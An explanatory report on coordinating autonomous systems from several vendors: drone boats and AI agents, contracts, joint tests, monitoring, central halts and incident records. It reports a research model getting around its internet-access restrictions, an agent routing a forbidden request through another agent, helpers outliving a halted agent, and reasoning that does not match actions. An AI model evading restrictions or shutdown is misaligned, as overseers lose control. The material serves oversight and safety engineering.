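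A boat can pass the boatbuilder's tests and its software can pass the software company's tests even if the link between them is faulty, and nobody may be responsible for that link. In GAO's *Robotic Autonomous Systems* (2026), Navy officials said that a lack of formal responsibilities for autonomous systems caused "inefficiencies and confusion". The auditors finished their work in March 2025, before the collision. The Navy has since put one executive in charge of buying autonomous systems, which should make it easier to assign responsibility for each link.

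### Feature interaction in telephone networks

Telephone engineers ran into a similar problem in the 1980s as they added services such as call waiting and call forwarding. Features that worked properly alone behaved badly together, and the engineers called this feature interaction.

Suppose Ana has call waiting, which plays a tone when a second person calls, and a feature that sends callers to voicemail when her line is busy. If someone calls while she is talking, both features respond to the same event. The telephone company can resolve the conflict by fixing the order, such as playing the tone for 15 seconds and then sending the caller to voicemail.

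Other cases need a decision about what the customer wants. Suppose Ben blocks calls from his phone to Carl, then calls Dana, who forwards her calls to Carl. The call reaches Carl because the block applies only to the number Ben dialled. Before engineers can fix this, someone has to decide whether the block should also apply to forwarded calls.

AI agents can get around each other's rules. For example, if the security agent forbids the release agent from contacting an outside service, the release agent might ask the testing agent to do it. The rule should therefore cover the whole chain of requests.

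In 1998 the software researchers Michael Jackson and Pamela Zave proposed arranging telephone features in a chain, in which each feature can change a call, stop it or pass it on. The order determines which feature takes precedence. Similarly, an owner could require every change to the live servers to pass a security check and then a budget check. This makes the outcome more predictable, but someone has to choose the order and review it whenever the owner adds a check.

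### Cooperating without prior agreement

Research on ad hoc teamwork studies how an agent can cooperate with unfamiliar teammates without agreeing on anything beforehand, as people do in a casual football match. Peter Stone and colleagues set out the problem in 2010. In one common approach, the agent has models of several types of teammate. It observes the unfamiliar teammate, updates the probability of each type, and chooses the action that best suits the likely types.

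Suppose a drone boat's software starts with two equally likely types. One usually turns right when boats meet and holds its course only 10 percent of the time. The other holds its course 90 percent of the time. If the newcomer holds its course once, the chance that it belongs to the second type is

0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1) = 90 percent

After a second encounter with the same result, the chance is about 99 percent.

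Before the first encounter, the software can only guess which of the two types the newcomer is, and a wrong guess may sink both boats. The newcomer might also fit neither type, or a software update might suddenly change its behaviour. If both boats are learning, each may adapt to behaviour that the other is about to drop.

RoboCup, a robot football competition, began testing ad hoc teamwork in 2013 by putting robots from different teams on the same side, though the organisers still provided a common message format. Ad hoc teamwork is a useful fallback when another system behaves unexpectedly, but an owner who can make the vendors agree beforehand should do so.

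### What a buyer can require

The buyer has the most influence before signing the contract. For two companies' drone boats, the requirements might look like this.

| Requirement | Example | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Common message format with tested meanings | "Stopped" means drifting with the engine off. The buyer stops each boat and checks how the others respond. | A situation arises that nobody defined. |
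| Declared intentions | Each boat sends its planned course for the next 30 seconds. | A boat leaves its planned course. |
| A rule for who yields | Moving boats avoid stopped ones. Otherwise, the boat with the other on its starboard side yields. | The boats' sensors disagree about their positions. |
| Notice of updates | The vendor gives 30 days' notice, and the buyer can refuse or reverse the update. | An urgent security fix can't wait. |
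| Joint acceptance tests | The vendors receive final payment only after their boats pass together. | The tests leave out a dangerous encounter. |
| One responsible integrator | One company must find and fix faults between the boats, with access to everyone's logs. | The integrator also sells one of the products and blames the others. |

The contract also has to cover a boat that stops reporting. Suppose every boat reports its status once a second, and the others assume a boat can't move once it has missed three reports. A boat travelling at 15 metres a second covers 45 metres in those three seconds. If it needs another 60 metres to turn away, it must be at least 105 metres from the silent boat when the reports stop.

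A shorter wait would reduce that distance but cause more false alarms. If one report in ten gets lost at random, a working boat will miss three in a row about three times an hour. Waiting for five missed reports instead of three reduces this to about once every 31 hours, but adds 30 metres to the distance. The buyer has to choose this limit, because vendors choosing separately may pick different ones.

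Updates quickly multiply the combinations of software versions to test. If three vendors each have two versions in service, there are 2<sup>3</sup> = 8 combinations, and with five vendors there are 32. The contract should therefore limit how long old versions can stay in use. If a vendor has to install an urgent fix, the buyer can keep that vendor's boats away from the others until they pass a joint test.

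Army Technology's *US DIU awards software contracts for Replicator initiative* reports that the Pentagon hired Swarm Aero, Anduril and L3Harris to develop some of its swarm software, and L3Harris would also serve as systems integrator. It isn't clear whether the contract paused in 2025 included that role.

Having one company both supply a system and integrate it with the others can save time, but that company may then have to judge whether its own product caused a fault. The buyer should keep its own copies of the message definitions, test results and logs. Otherwise, it may lose them when it changes integrators.

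The same requirements work for software agents. The release agent could declare that it is about to change the orders table, and the database agent could postpone a backup until the change is complete. If both declare conflicting work at once, the contract might give priority to the agent whose job is harder to interrupt.

### What interface standards cover in 2026

Agent2Agent provides a common message format and some help with updates. Agentic AI Foundation says version 1.0, released in March 2026, lets agents negotiate which version to use. Microsoft (2026) adds that this version clarified parts of the earlier draft that two companies could have interpreted differently.

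The protocol doesn't describe what an agent does inside its own process, as the Agentic AI Foundation acknowledges. *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway* (Lin, 2026) points out that an operator still has to decide which agents can reach each other. The protocol also has no general rule for which of two agents should yield when their tasks conflict. An agent could therefore follow the protocol perfectly and still ask for a change that ruins another agent's backup.

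Adoption of the Agent2Agent (A2A) protocol is hard to judge. The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations* describes broad support and growing use by companies, while Rijo's *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)* (2026) reports that only 5 of 22 AI firms use it. Both can be true, because an organisation can support a standard without using it much. A buyer should ask for a demonstration with the exact products it plans to use.

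Military standards leave a similar gap. STANAG 4586, a NATO standard, helps one control station work with drones from different makers. It defines five levels of control, from receiving a drone's sensor data indirectly to controlling its whole flight, including launch and landing. The US Navy's Unmanned Maritime Autonomy Architecture defines how the parts of a vessel's autonomy software connect, so that the Navy can replace one company's part with another's. Neither standard by itself ensures that two companies' vehicles will make compatible decisions when they meet.

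Systems from different vendors have made more progress in sharing information than in coordinating their movements. Seapower (2026) carries a company account of an exercise in which Anduril's seabed system received tracks from Ultra Maritime's sonar and passed them to operators through the Navy's control system. This is encouraging, but sharing a vehicle's position is easier than agreeing which vehicle should move.

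Civilian rules don't provide a collision-avoidance standard for drone boats either. In 2024 a pleasure boat ran over a government research drone on Lake Erie. *NTSB Calls for New Rules for Uncrewed Vessels After Lake Erie Collision* (Schuler, 2026) reports that the US National Transportation Safety Board found the drone was difficult to detect and lacked proper monitoring. *Lake Erie Accident Report Faults ‘Uncrewed Vessel’ Watchstanding* (Swanson, 2026) reports the board's finding that no standard covers collision avoidance for such vessels. The two boats had different owners, so this wasn't same-side harm, but without a standard, buyers of drone boats can't simply require vendors to comply with one.

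### One vendor or several

An owner can avoid many of these problems by buying everything from one company. That company can use the same definitions throughout and test its products together, and the owner knows whom to call when they clash. Conflicts can still occur, though. On GitHub, pull requests from the same product conflicted in a fifth of the sampled pairs. Switching to another vendor may also be expensive if the company raises its prices.

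The main safety argument for using a second vendor is that identical systems can fail together. In July 2024, for example, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers.

Suppose a fleet has 20 drone boats, and each vendor's software has a 2 percent chance of a fault that disables every boat running it during a mission. If the faults are independent, the chances are as follows.

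| Result | One vendor | Two vendors with 10 boats each |
|---|---|---|
| No boats disabled | 98% | 96.04% |
| 10 boats disabled | 0% | 3.92% |
| All 20 disabled | 2% | 0.04% |

If the mission needs only 10 boats, a second vendor reduces the chance of failure from 2 percent to 0.04 percent, which is worthwhile as long as joining the two systems adds less than about 2 percentage points of risk. If the mission needs 15 boats, a second vendor raises the chance of failure to 3.96 percent even if the join works perfectly, so one vendor is safer.

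Real faults are seldom fully independent. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 versions of a program that students, working separately, had written from the same specification. Several versions failed on the same inputs much more often than they would have if their faults were independent. Two AI vendors may also build their agents on the same model. If half of the 2 percent risk comes from that model, using two vendors still leaves about a 1 percent chance of losing all 20 boats.

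One vendor is usually better for agents that constantly change the same files or servers, because they have many chances to clash. A second vendor is more useful for boats that patrol separate areas, since they rarely meet, or for an agent that checks another's work. An owner that stays with one vendor can still reduce the risk of a shared failure by installing each update on a few boats a week before the rest.

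## Testing the systems together, stopping them and learning from incidents

If a contract requires two companies' drone boats to pass a joint test, someone has to design the test and decide what counts as passing. Testing each boat or agent alone isn't enough. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves that two agents can each be safe on every input when they run alone and still be unsafe as a pair.

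For example, one agent might only send file names to other agents, while a second deletes any file whose name another agent sends it. Neither would delete anything when run alone, because the second would receive no names. When they run together, the first could send the names of files containing customer records, and the second would delete them.

The proof shows that such pairs exist but doesn't show that they are common. Testing each agent separately is still worthwhile, because it's much easier to find a fault in one agent than in five. Separate tests also provide more assurance when the agents share little, because agents with no files, machines or messages in common have few ways to harm each other.

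### A joint test

Reid and colleagues recommend testing the whole system in the configuration the owner will deploy, starting with a few agents and a limited set of actions. Testers can begin with normal work and then add faults one at a time.

| Condition | Drone boats from two companies | The company with five agents |
|---|---|---|
| Normal load | The boats patrol and cross paths as on an ordinary day. | The agents do a day's releases, backups and clean-ups. |
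| Delayed messages | Position reports arrive five seconds late. | A request reaches the database agent ten minutes late. |
| Lost identification | One boat's transponder goes silent. | The release agent's credential expires in the middle of a job. |
| Stalled member | One boat loses power in another's path, as happened off California in 2025. | The testing agent crashes while it holds a lock. |
| Outdated plan | One boat has yesterday's patrol areas. | The cost agent has last week's list of reserved machines. |
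| Surprise newcomer | A friendly boat that isn't on the schedule arrives. | Another team launches an agent that changes the same servers. |

After testing the five faults separately, testers can try the ten pairs. *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (2026) cites earlier research on software faults that appear only under particular combinations of settings. *MA-Mesh* (2026) includes a test scenario that sets separately for each agent whether it will crash, work from altered instructions or pass on corrupted messages, so several faults can occur at once. This can reveal combinations nobody thought of, but it makes it harder to tell which fault caused the damage.

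Small faults can have large effects. In *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026), researchers delayed one message by one second in ChatDev, a team of agents that writes software. Runs took 59 seconds longer on average, but the median increase was only 6.6 seconds, so a few very slow runs account for most of the average. Even a few slow runs can cause harm if a lease expires while an agent is still working.

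Testers also have to check the final result, because many failures produce no error message. In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran teams of AI agents more than 29,000 times and disrupted messages between them. Of the 15,882 faults that took effect, 80 percent ended in a failed task. Among the failures with complete records, 21 percent gave no immediate sign that anything was wrong. When part of a message was missing, that share rose to 76 percent.

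Teams with a flat structure succeeded 53 percent of the time despite the faults, compared with about 3 percent for chains and hierarchies. They did better mainly because their agents could get the missing information by another route. The researchers caused these faults deliberately, so the figures don't show how often real teams fail.

### What to count

Testers should count harms, near misses, blocked work and false alarms. If they counted only harms, a fleet that never moved would get a perfect score. For example, two versions of the boats' software might produce these results in 300 runs each.

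| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 0 | 0 |
| Near misses, with boats less than 20 metres apart | 24 | 3 |
| Unfinished patrols | 6 | 90 |
| Needless emergency stops | 15 | 210 |

Version B has fewer near misses, but mostly because its boats keep stopping. If the patrols matter, neither version is good enough yet.

Testers need to define a near miss before they start. Gadsden and Outteridge, British defence analysts, describe a definition of a near miss in friendly fire that they agreed on with colleagues from the United States, Canada and Australia. It covers a shooter who recognises a friend at the last minute and holds fire, and one who fires and misses.

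Software agents have equivalents of both. A final check might stop the cost agent from deleting a reserved machine. The agent might also delete the machine on a night when nobody happens to need it. The second case is more worrying because only luck prevented the damage, whereas the first shows that the check works.

### What a clean record proves

Version A's 300 runs without a collision are weaker evidence than they seem. If the true chance of a collision in each run is *p*, the chance of *n* clean runs in a row is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The 95 percent upper limit on *p* is the value that makes this chance 5 percent:

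(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3 / *n*

After 300 clean runs, the true rate could therefore still be as high as 1 percent. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommend this rule to surgeons who have not yet had a disaster with a procedure. They say it works when there are more than 30 cases.

| Clean runs | Upper limit on the rate of harm | Harms at that rate, with 200 encounters a day |
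|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 2 a day |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1 every 5 days |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 every 50 days |

The true rate may be far below the limit. But Iwasaki and Yoshida (2005) point out that after no events in *n* cases, it is still quite possible for three to occur in the next *n*. The boats could have three collisions in their next 300 runs even if nothing about them changed.

A single collision in 300 runs raises the limit to about 1.6 percent. Fixing the fault doesn't bring it back to 1 percent, because the corrected software is a new version and needs its own test runs.

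A clean record is also weak evidence of safety in rare conditions. If a boat loses its identification in 2 percent of encounters, 300 ordinary runs will include only about six such cases. Six runs without a collision are compatible with a collision rate of up to 39 percent when identification fails. Testers should therefore create these faults deliberately.

### Why repeated runs are not independent

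The rule of 3/*n* assumes that the trials are independent, but repeated runs of the same software rarely are. Suppose the 300 runs consist of ten encounters, each repeated 30 times. If the software always does the same thing in a given encounter, the testers have only ten results, and the upper limit is 26 percent.

Usually the repeats vary somewhat. If *r* is the correlation between repeats of one encounter, a common approximation for the number of independent runs is

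300 / (1 + 29*r*)

Even a correlation of 0.1 makes the 300 runs equivalent to about 77 independent runs, which raises the limit from 1 percent to about 4 percent. Testers therefore learn more from a new encounter than from another repeat, so they should vary the weather, timing, starting positions and workload.

Changing the model may help less than expected. When Zhou and colleagues compared the same faulty cases under different conditions, switching to another model fixed at most 4.5 percent of the failures, while switching to a flat team structure fixed between 19 and 27 percent. Most cases that failed with one model also failed with another, so tests on three models are not independent of one another.

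An owner can run 30,000 varied encounters between software agents, but not between boats at sea. Simulation can cover that many boat encounters if it is realistic enough, and a smaller sea trial can check whether it is. If near misses occur in 8 percent of simulated encounters but 25 percent of those at sea, a lack of collisions in the simulator is weak evidence that the boats will avoid them at sea. Near misses suit this comparison because they are much more common than collisions.

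### Boundary-and-range alerts

Even a good joint test leaves out some encounters, so the owner also has to monitor the systems in operation. *Interactive Execution Monitoring of Agent Teams* (Wilkins, Lee and Berry, 2003) describes an early monitoring program for Army units with hundreds of soldiers, vehicles and robots. The program alerts the commander when one unit is inside another's boundary and within weapons range of it. Alerting on range alone would have produced far too many warnings, because friendly units usually operate close together.

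This rule would have applied to I Troop in February 1991, when it was a kilometre inside the neighbouring division's sector and within range of the American engineers. The alert would have worked only if the program had the current boundary and both units' positions. The rule would also miss a unit that stays in its own area but points its weapons the wrong way, a case the developers left for future work.

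The program has a separate check for planned fire. If someone requests fire on a target too close to friendly troops, the program prompts that person to confirm. If they do, it immediately warns the troops near the target.

In a simulated battle, the battalion's copy of the program issued 78 alerts, nine of them about friendly fire. All but five of the alerts came in the last 90 minutes, about one every 74 seconds. The developers and their military experts judged that the program had caught every important situation and that fewer than 10 percent of the alerts were unnecessary. This is encouraging, but they were judging their own program and had tested it only in simulation.

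Too many false alarms make people ignore real ones. Wilkins and colleagues cite a study of a children's intensive care unit in which 86 percent of alarms were false. To avoid this, their program waits 120 seconds before repeating a friendly-fire alert about the same unit. But a vehicle at 30 kilometres an hour covers a kilometre in that time. Allowing an earlier repeat if the units move much closer together would be safer.

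A similar rule works for software, where file ownership corresponds to the boundary and what an agent's account can change corresponds to its weapons range. The monitor could raise an alert when an agent opens a file that belongs to another agent and that it has permission to change, and ignore agents that can only read the file. The monitor should also pause the agent while waiting for a person to respond, because an agent that makes two changes a second could make 240 in two minutes.

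Reid and colleagues recommend setting a maximum workload for each reviewer and pausing low-priority agents when alerts exceed it. If each alert takes three minutes to check, one person can handle at most 20 an hour. The owner can find a realistic limit by planting known errors among the alerts. If reviewers catch 18 of 20 planted errors when checking 10 alerts an hour but only 9 when checking 20 an hour, the limit should be closer to 10.

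### How fast a central halt works

An alert is useful only if someone can stop the system in time. In September 2026 an OpenAI research model got around restrictions on its internet access. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it manually.

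OpenAI has since built a central system for stopping research jobs. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system halts a job's model output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause the job. It covers every research job that runs a model, including training, evaluation and data processing, but not the products customers use, which have their own shutdown procedures.

凤凰网科技's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report from November, explains how the system works:

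1. The monitoring system sends the job's identification number to Control Room.
2. The next time the job asks a model for output, the software running the model checks whether the job still has permission.
3. If Control Room has marked the job as stopped, the software refuses the request.

The delay of up to 35 seconds comes from a cache, which briefly stores earlier permissions so that the software doesn't have to check again for every request. OpenAI is trying to make the stop immediate. If Control Room itself fails, the software rejects all requests until Control Room recovers. That safeguard already covers all research on OpenAI's most advanced models, and the company is extending it to other research.

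The 35 seconds start only when a person or system decides to stop the job. If Control Room had been available in September and the person had ordered a stop as soon as they acknowledged the alert, the run could have ended in under 19 minutes instead of nearly three hours. Most of those 19 minutes would have been spent detecting the problem.

A halt that takes 35 seconds suits research jobs better than moving machines. In that time, a boat moving at 15 metres a second travels 525 metres, and an agent making two changes a second makes 70. Control Room stops a model's output, so a program the agent has already started could keep running unless something else stops it.

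### Who may stop what, and what state it is left in

An owner should decide before deployment how the systems will be stopped, because simply halting one can make matters worse. A stopped boat may become an obstacle, and a stopped agent may leave work half done.

| System | Who may halt it | How quickly | State to leave it in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone boat | Its own safety software or any fleet operator | Within a second or two | Clear of other boats' routes if it can still move, with a warning signal on |
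| Flying drone | Its own safety software or any fleet operator | Within a few seconds | Landing in a column of air that no other drone is using |
| Release agent | Product team or security team | Before its next change | All servers on the same software version |
| Database agent | Data team, or the security team in an emergency | At the next safe point, or immediately if it is doing damage | The table fully moved or back where it was |

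More people should be able to stop a system than to restart it, since a needless stop usually does less harm than a dangerous restart. But the decision to stop a whole fleet should belong to a fleet commander who knows where all the systems are, because halting 20 boats at once could leave 20 obstacles in a shipping lane.

Refusing all requests when the central system fails is sensible for research jobs, which can wait. A flying drone can't stay in the air until the system comes back, so it needs an onboard landing procedure that works without the central system.

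Halting an agent can also let its locks expire before its work is finished. Suppose the database agent stops halfway through moving the orders table, and its ten-minute lease on the table then expires. The release agent could take the lease and start changing a half-moved table. Halting an agent should therefore transfer its lease to a person, who releases it after checking or repairing the table.

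Stopping an agent must also stop any helpers it has started. Reid and colleagues recommend passing the shutdown signal to every helper and giving agents a maximum lifetime, so that any helper the signal misses eventually shuts itself down. During tests, the owner should check that both methods work and measure the time from the first sign of trouble to the last action by any helper.

Restarting can also cause damage. On 4 March 2026, a safety mechanism at OpenAI had paused some of the software that assigns computers to models. OpenAI (2026) reports that other programs kept queuing changes during the pause, based on outdated information. When the pause ended, all the changes ran at once and took many computers out of service. Several models had errors and delays for about half an hour.

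OpenAI said it would add protection against large batches of queued changes after a pause. An owner can go further by discarding the queue and making each program read the current state before it plans new changes. Amazon switched off its address programs after the 2025 outage and planned to fix them before turning them back on.

### How British analysts found the causes of friendly fire

After an incident, investigators need to find out more than who fired, as a British inquiry into the 2003 invasion of Iraq shows. Near Basra on 25 March, a British tank commander saw heat sources across a canal and took them for enemy soldiers. He got permission to fire, and his first shell landed near two British tanks and injured several crewmen. Minutes later, one of the tanks reversed and he mistook it for an enemy vehicle. His second shell hit the other tank and killed two men.

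The commander misidentified the tanks, but the board of inquiry found many earlier failures. The brigade's planners didn't know about a dam that could have made the orders clearer, because it was missing from one series of maps. Officers had not properly briefed changes to the boundaries between units. Reports of the heat sources mostly left out map references, and the tank's position instruments were inaccurate. If the crew had plotted the target correctly, they would have seen that it was on the friendly side of the canal.

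Gadsden and Outteridge describe how a British team compared such inquiries. The team chose ten incidents whose records were detailed and reliable enough. For each one, the analysts built a timeline of numbered events. They then listed every contributing factor, however minor, sorted it into one of 12 categories, and linked it to the event where it occurred.

Problems with communication and information were the most common, and equipment problems were rare. The analysts also counted 22 problems with thinking (such as expectation and workload), 15 with teamwork, and 14 with training and rehearsal before deployment.

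Ten well-documented incidents may not represent all friendly fire. The count of 10 for situational awareness is also too low, because the analysts often put these problems in a more specific category, such as sharing information. But the results still support the team's conclusion that better equipment alone won't solve the problem.

The inquiries were hard to compare because each board chose its own method. Gadsden and Outteridge therefore recommend collecting the same basic data from both the shooter and the target as soon as possible after every incident. They also recommend interviewing people separately and, where the law permits, without assigning blame. Training exercises can supply the data on near misses that wartime records lack.

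### An incident record for AI agents

An owner of AI agents can record the same information automatically. If the cost agent deletes a machine that the testing agent has reserved for midnight, the record might look like this.

| Question | Cost agent | Testing agent |
|---|---|---|
| What did it do? | Deleted machine 14 at 23:00 | Tried to start a test on machine 14 at 00:00 |
| What information did it use? | Usage figures from 22:55, which showed no activity | Its reservation from 16:10 |
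| Who authorised it? | Finance, through a standing order to delete idle machines | A product manager, through a request for a nightly test |
| What did it assume about the other? | No other agent needs an idle machine. | Other agents check reservations before they delete anything. |
| Which version was running? | The agent's software and model versions | The agent's software and model versions |

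The two assumptions explain the incident. Each agent acted within its instructions, but nobody had told the cost agent to check the reservations.

Ordinary software can log the actions, information, authority and versions. The assumptions are harder to record, because they may exist only in the model's reasoning. An agent can state its assumptions before each risky action, which is better than asking it for an explanation afterwards. Reid and colleagues warn that a model's written reasoning doesn't always match what it goes on to do. Investigators should therefore check the stated assumptions against the data the agent read.

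The company should keep the same record for near misses, since outside data won't cover them. According to Reid and colleagues, public databases mostly contain failures that caused visible harm, and companies seldom publish the subtler ones they discover internally. Reid and colleagues also suggest asking reviewers to reconstruct completed jobs from the logs. If reviewers can't work out why machine 14 disappeared, the logs are incomplete.

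Once the company has corrected the cost agent's instructions, testers can replay the incident with the original times and then with different ones. A fix that works when the testing agent reserves the machine at 16:10 might still fail if the agent reserves it one second before the deletion.
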